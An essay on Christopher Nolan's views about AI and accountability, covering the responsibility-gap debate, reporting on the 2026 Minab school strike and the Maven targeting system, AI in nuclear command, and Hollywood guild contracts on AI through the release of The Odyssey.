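Some philosophers think that in certain cases nobody is responsible for what a machine does. Andreas Matthias named this the "responsibility gap" in 2004. He argued that we can fairly hold people responsible for a machine only if they can predict and control what it does. A machine that learns from experience acts on rules that its makers did not write and cannot fully foresee. Some of the harm it does will therefore be outside anyone's control, and blaming the manufacturer or operator for it would be unjust.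 Robert Sparrow extended the argument to autonomous weapons in 2007. He argued that the programmer may have warned the army that the weapon could pick unexpected targets, the commander does not choose those targets, and punishing the weapon makes no sense.

Johannes Himmelreich replied in 2019 that the commander does have the kind of control that matters. Officers cannot predict every shot human soldiers will fire either, and we still hold them responsible for their orders. The reply seems right for most real cases. Anyone who knowingly deploys an unpredictable system has chosen to take a risk, often on behalf of other people, and can be asked to justify that choice. How much blame is fair is less clear when everyone took reasonable precautions and the harm happened anyway. In those cases "the system did it" may be partly true, which Nolan does not allow for.

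### The school in Minab

AI was already in "the defense infrastructure" when Nolan told the New York audience it would go there. The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Google worked on the project until 2018, when it withdrew after employee protests and Palantir stepped in, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. The project began by sorting drone footage. Its successor, the Maven Smart System, combines radar signals, satellite images and intercepted communications in a single picture of the battlefield, and recommends targets and weapons. The Pentagon merged Claude with it in late 2024, according to Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026). US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the Iran war, by the White House's count.

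On the war's first day, 28 February 2026, a US strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission reported that two cruise missiles had killed 157 people, 123 of them children. Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 adults. The school's site had once been part of a military base.

President Trump at first tried to blame Iran for the strike, according to Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School*. Others suspected AI, and more than 120 Democratic members of Congress wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, to ask how far the military had relied on it. GZERO Media cites the Minab strike as a case of AI becoming the focus of blame without evidence that it was used. Investigators considered whether AI was involved, according to The New York Times (2026), but officials told the newspaper in March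 that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and called it "human error in wartime".

A week later, Albergotti (2026) gave the fullest version of that explanation in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. His sources, who included former military officials, thought the base had probably been on a US target list for years. Analysts had missed a new wall and a separate entrance in the satellite images, as well as public information about the school. People would have reviewed the target again in the day or two before the strike, but their information was old and gave them little reason to doubt it. Albergotti argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since a simple internet search could have found the school.

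Later reports described more human failures. An analyst had flagged the changes at the site in 2019, but the note went unseen because the military's systems were not connected, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarised by The Decoder. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* relays a CNN report in which three sources said that the Pentagon's targeting software prompted staff to recheck old intelligence, but that staff ignored repeated warnings for the sake of "expediency".

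In October Bloomberg again linked Maven to the strike, citing people involved in the Pentagon's internal review. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises Bloomberg's findings. Military records still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and Maven included it among the sites it recommended for attack on the first day. Some staff at Central Command, which ran the campaign, trusted Maven's recommendations too much. The software had cut work on target lists from hours to minutes, and the specialists in preventing civilian harm never assessed the site. Bloomberg did not report that Maven had ordered the strike.

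The two explanations conflict less than the headlines suggest. People let a record go out of date, software turned the record into a recommendation, and other people trusted the recommendation. Bloomberg's account of Maven's role deserves more weight because its sources took part in the review, while some of Albergotti's were describing how targeting normally works. But both accounts relied on anonymous sources, and Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

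There is good evidence that the United States hit the school and that its information about the site was years out of date. Nobody has shown publicly that the United States would have spared the school without Maven, since the site may have been on the target list anyway. Claude's role is also unclear. The New York Times reported that Claude does not directly create targets, whereas The Decoder says the combined system suggested about 1,000 on the first day. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played. A company can't easily answer for its system when it can't find out how a customer used it.

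The Pentagon could settle much of this by releasing its findings on the strike. Investigators sent them to Central Command in April, and an official told CNN that the delay since then came from having to examine failures that went back years, according to Egypt Independent. In July, more than 120 days after the strike, the Associated Press (2026) found that the administration had yet to directly accept the blame. Lawmakers demanded the findings that month (Stewart and Ali, 2026). Bloomberg's sources said in October that senior officials planned to hold them back until after the midterm elections. In late November, after the elections, the Pentagon had still not published them.

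In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, the law professor Rebecca Crootof (2026) thinks that blaming the technology would be a mistake even if AI did play a part. She points to decisions made long before the strike. From 2022 the Pentagon hired about 166 people to reduce civilian harm, partly because a study of more than 2,000 incidents had traced half of those in Afghanistan to misidentified targets. Under Hegseth it eliminated the posts. Crootof also shows that the problem is older than modern AI. In 1988 the USS Vincennes's combat system labelled an Iranian airliner a fighter jet. The crew shot it down, killing 290 people, although other data in front of them contradicted the label.

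This supports Nolan's view that there are people behind a system's mistakes. He expected those people to blame the machine, but within two weeks of the Minab strike officials were telling reporters that humans were at fault, without naming any. Crootof explains why saying so may have few consequences for them. If nobody acted wilfully, nobody is criminally liable, and neither international nor US law gives the victims of a wartime accident a remedy. The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, which would change the legal position, but its finding is not a verdict.

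### Nuclear weapons

Reports differ on whether Nolan said AI systems will ultimately be "charged with" nuclear weapons (The Verge) or "in charge of" them (Variety, reprinted by Euronews). The first phrase could mean that AI performs some task within a nuclear force, while the second suggests that AI controls one. In both versions, Nolan says "we're doomed" if people can treat the AI as separate from those who program and use it.

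No nuclear power says it wants AI to control its weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use them. The next month Congress made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's nuclear decision. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of bringing AI into nuclear command and control, the systems a state uses to decide on and carry out a nuclear strike. These commitments are weak. The US-China statement has no means of verification and does not cover Russia, and General Assembly resolutions do not bind states. Still, they are all at odds with the future Nolan described.

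They offer less protection against AI in a supporting role. In October 2026 the retired general David Petraeus said he believed a human had made the final call at Minab. If he was right, the strike would have met the standard Biden and Xi set for nuclear weapons, because a human made the decision. The failure lay in the information that person received and in how little anyone checked it. A president deciding whether an incoming attack is real may have only minutes, far less time than Central Command's staff had.

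US Strategic Command, which is responsible for nuclear operations, may already be using Maven. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that the US military was using it in every combatant command by March 2026. Taken literally, that includes Strategic Command, although the article seems to refer to regional commands. Even if Strategic Command does use Maven, using a digital map is very different from giving AI the authority to launch weapons.

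Two months before the panel, Nolan told Mecklin how he thought a nuclear war might start, and did not mention AI. He thought governments might come to see small "tactical" nuclear weapons as ordinary arms, use them on a battlefield and escalate from there. He was hearing the weapons discussed this way at both ends of the political spectrum, and said this was now the conversation he feared most. He considered this route to war far more likely than the one in *Dr. Strangelove*, where bombers receive the wrong signal.

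## AI in filmmaking, from the 2023 strikes to "The Odyssey"

SAG-AFTRA, the US screen actors' union, called a strike on 13 July 2023, two days before Nolan's panel in New York. The Writers Guild of America (WGA), which represents screenwriters, had been on strike since 2 May. Both unions wanted better pay and limits on what studios could do with AI.

That evening, according to Rolling Stone UK, Nolan said the labour disputes and the worries about AI were "all ultimately born from the same thing", the need to maintain accountability when you innovate with technology. He said that summer that he would not start another film until the strike ended.

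### What the unions won in 2023

The WGA asked for rules barring studios from using AI to write or rewrite scripts, treating its output as source material, or training it on members' work. The studios rejected all three and offered annual meetings about advances in technology, according to the union's list of proposals, as quoted by LMU, a university in Los Angeles.

The rule on source material was about writers' pay and credit. Writers earn more for writing a screenplay from scratch than for rewriting a draft, so a studio could have saved money by having AI produce a rough screenplay and hiring a writer only to fix it. The contract that ended the strike rules this out. WGA's *Know Your Rights* explains that a writer given an AI-generated screenplay counts as its first writer, so the studio cannot pay only a rewrite fee.

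The writers' union and the studios reached their agreement on 24 September 2023, according to Akin Gump's *AI Concerns of WGA and SAG-AFTRA*. Studios must now tell writers when material they give them comes from AI. Writers may use AI if the studio consents, but the studio can't require them to, according to the summary by WGA (2023). The union got much less than it had asked for on training, keeping only the right to argue that the contract or the law already forbids companies to train AI on its members' scripts. Even so, Fortune (2023) reports that Tom Davenport, a professor of information technology at Babson College, hoped the deal would be a model for other creative industries.

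The actors worried most about digital replicas, computer-made copies of a performer's face, body or voice. When SAG-AFTRA announced its strike, its chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, said the studios wanted to scan background actors, pay them for one day and use the scans forever. The studios denied this and said their offer let them use a scan only in the film they had hired the actor for. The strike ended in November 2023 with a contract that requires studios to get a performer's consent before making a replica. When a studio uses a replica in place of a performer it has hired, it generally pays the performer for the days they would have worked.

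Nolan's union, the Directors Guild of America (DGA), had settled in June without a strike. Its deal confirmed that generative AI cannot replace the duties members perform, Screen Daily reported.

Nolan's idea of a common source fits the writers' dispute well. A studio could have paid a writer less by pretending that a machine was the first author, which is close to what Nolan accused companies of doing with algorithms. The idea fits the actors' dispute less well, because a studio that reuses an actor's face without asking may be open about who made the decision. The actors wanted to be paid and to have a say in that decision.

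### Nolan on AI as a film tool

In the 2023 WIRED interview, Nolan told Streshinsky that the kind of machine learning behind deepfakes was an extraordinary step forward for visual effects and sound. He expected it to be powerful for creating environments, because it draws on huge amounts of data about what things look like and how light falls on different materials. He thought it might finally break the barrier between animation and photography. But it does this by reconstructing real images that other people made, which he said raised significant issues of artists' rights. The WGA's failed demand on training was about the same problem.

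None of this made him want to change how he works. He told Streshinsky he was an old-fashioned analogue filmmaker who shoots on film and tries to surround his actors with a complete reality. He does use computers for jobs such as painting out safety wires after a dangerous stunt.

He later told the film magazine *Empire* that AI could not have predicted the success of *Oppenheimer*. That is plausible for any system that forecasts from past hits, since there were few three-hour films about physicists to learn from. But few people expected such a success either, so the example mostly shows that hits are hard to predict.

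### President of the Directors Guild

Delegates to the DGA's convention elected Nolan president on 20 September 2025. According to DGA (2025), he already chaired the AI committee of the guild, which represents more than 19,500 directors and members of their teams. That November, a letter to members from Nolan and the guild's executive director, Russell Hollander, listed the "creative and legal issues" of AI among the problems they would have to address. Much more of the letter was about tax credits and the cost of the health plan (Nolan and Hollander (2025), in *A Message from DGA President Christopher Nolan*).

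Nolan told the trade publication Deadline that directors generally don't own the copyright in their films but do receive residuals (further payments when a film is shown again or sold to another outlet). They therefore lose money if the owner fails to make the most of the copyright. *Christopher Nolan Says Directors Aren't Entirely Protected Against AI* quotes him as saying that the guild had excellent protections on AI, "but that's not enough". He wanted directors to have a say in how the industry uses AI and in the legal framework around it.

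The guild reached a new agreement with the studios on 9 June 2026, and members approved it later that month "by overwhelming margin", in the words of DGA (2026). It runs from July 2026 to the end of June 2030. According to highlights DGA (2026) published before the vote, it renews the 2023 rule that a person must perform members' work and adds that the director controls any AI-generated footage. The guild advises television directors that "footage is footage", whether it comes from a camera, a computer or something else. The employer must also consult them before using generative AI in connection with a picture's creative elements (DGA's *Episodic Director Creative Rights* (2026)).

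Studios must also tell directors during hiring negotiations whether and how they will use AI on the project, according to TheWrap's *DGA Unveils New Labor Contract Details*. If a studio licenses a director's work to train a generative AI system, it has to notify the guild. According to the Miami Herald's *DGA's board backs tentative contract with major studios*, the studios will also pay for a programme to improve directors' AI skills, so the guild evidently expects its members to use the technology.

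The rule on footage comes close to what Nolan asked for at the New York panel, because it makes one named person responsible for a shot even if software made it. The rule also benefits directors by protecting their authority on set.

The guild did not get a share of the money from public AI models. Disney had planned to launch such a model with OpenAI, but the plan collapsed earlier in 2026 when OpenAI shut down Sora, its video generator. Insiders told TheWrap that the studios did not want to negotiate over hypothetical licences. The writers did not win a guaranteed fee either. The WGA's 2026 contract requires a studio to give written notice when it licenses scripts to train a public AI system, and the union can then discuss payment, according to Jackson Lewis' *AI Stays at Center Stage at Entertainment Industry Collective Bargaining Talks*. The actors gained something more immediate in 2026,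 a bargaining process that applies when a producer wants to give a synthetic performer a role a human would otherwise play.

### "The Odyssey" and the glass horse

*The Odyssey* opened in July 2026, three weeks after the guild's vote. Nolan shot the whole film on IMAX cameras and travelled widely to make it. Its star, Matt Damon, had said it felt like his last chance to work on a film of this kind. Nolan told The Telegraph he found this defeatist.

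In the same interview, he said that AI was arriving at "exactly the wrong time" for filmmaking (Lindsay, 2026, *Christopher Nolan Says AI Is Hitting at 'Exactly the Wrong Time'*). He argued that after years of heavily virtual productions, audiences wanted something more tactile. He pointed to *Backrooms* and *Obsession*, two surprise hits with young audiences that summer, and to his own children's immediate, harsh judgment of "AI slop". But he said that this did not make every aspect of the technology "useless or meaningless", according to Lopez (2026), in *Christopher Nolan defends human creativity over AI ahead of The Odyssey release*. In a separate interview with AFP, he called the idea that AI could replace human creativity wholesale "total nonsense".

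When Hugo Travers, who runs the French YouTube channel Hugo Décrypte, interviewed Nolan, he suggested the Trojan horse as a metaphor for AI. Nolan replied that everybody knows the Greeks are inside: "It's a transparent horse, it's made of glass." GamesRadar+'s *As several AI versions of The Odyssey emerge* also quotes him calling young people's suspicion of AI "very healthy". He thought people should be just as sceptical about the motives of those who offer it, and expected this scepticism to help people get the best out of the technology.

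The Trojan horse metaphor is less flattering to the makers of AI than the Oppenheimer comparison Nolan used in 2023. The Greeks built the horse to deceive, while Oppenheimer agonised over what he had built. In NTI's reading of Nolan's film, even Odysseus comes to regret the horse.

Elon Musk, who had attacked the film's casting, announced that month that Grok Imagine, an AI video tool, would make a full-length *Odyssey* before the end of 2026. He wrote in a post quoted by Film-News that it would be "historically accurate and true to the art of Homer". Another company planned to release a fully AI-generated version that summer and admitted that it would be inferior to Nolan's. The guild's contract has little effect on such films because it binds only the employers who sign it. Copyright would protect the images and dialogue of Nolan's film, but it doesn't prevent anyone from adapting Homer's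 poem.

George Lucas, the creator of *Star Wars*, took nearly the opposite view of AI in an interview with the magazine A Rabbit's Foot. Dunn (2026), in *Nolan and Lucas Have VERY Different Stances About AI in Movies*, quotes him as saying that AI makes it much easier to make films and "There's nothing you can do about it. That's progress, it's the future." The union contracts suggest that people can do a good deal about the terms of AI's use in cinema, even if he is right that nobody can keep it out. Nolan also relies on the public's judgement of AI, while Lucas, complaining about focus groups, said the audience doesn't know what it wants to see.

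### Has the public rejected AI?

Nolan told Travers that he had never seen a technology advance so rapidly and be "so completely rejected by the public". This is wrong if he meant that people don't use AI. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users, and Alphabet said in October that Google's Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users. The young people Nolan singled out use AI too. A Gallup study of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, which 404 Media reported in November, found that 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion.

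He is more accurate about public opinion, at least in the United States. In an AP-NORC poll published in October, 64% of US adults said AI was developing too fast and only 8% said too slowly. In November, Our World in Data compared five surveys and found that more Americans were negative than positive about AI in every one. Opinion varies more elsewhere. Ipsos surveyed 32 countries in 2026 and found that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, while those in Europe and North America were more nervous.

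Many people evidently distrust AI and use it anyway. In terms of Nolan's metaphor, they can see the Greeks inside the glass horse and are still pulling it into the city.

His claim is easier to defend if he meant only AI-made films and videos, which is what "AI slop" usually refers to. Someone who asks a chatbot for advice may still not want to pay for an AI-generated film. But his evidence is thin even for this narrower claim. Two hits show that young audiences like films he considers handmade, which is little evidence of how the same people would respond to a good film made with AI.

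### How far his view has changed

Nolan sounds more hostile to AI in film than he did in 2023. That year he looked forward to what machine learning would do for visual effects, but by July 2026 he was talking mainly about why audiences did not want AI. Dunn overstates Nolan's position by describing him as completely rejecting AI in films. Nolan still accepted that parts of it might be useful, and told Travers that technology would always bring "great gifts". He had never planned to use much AI himself.

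His job explains some of the change. In 2023 artists' rights were a problem for somebody to deal with, and as president of the DGA he later had to help. In November 2026 he said the guild was concentrating on "holding the studios to account for protecting their copyrights", adding, "We can't do that" (Lindsay 2026, *Christopher Nolan Previews DGA's Next Phase of AI Protections*). Directors therefore depend on the studios they bargain against to defend the value of their work, and the studios may prefer to sell licences. The credits of *The Odyssey* carry a notice against using the film to train AI.

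On a podcast that month, Nolan also complained, as he had on the New York panel, that companies use the term "AI" to escape responsibility. According to *Christopher Nolan says studios must protect films from AI recreations*, he invoked Frankenstein's monster this time instead of Oppenheimer.
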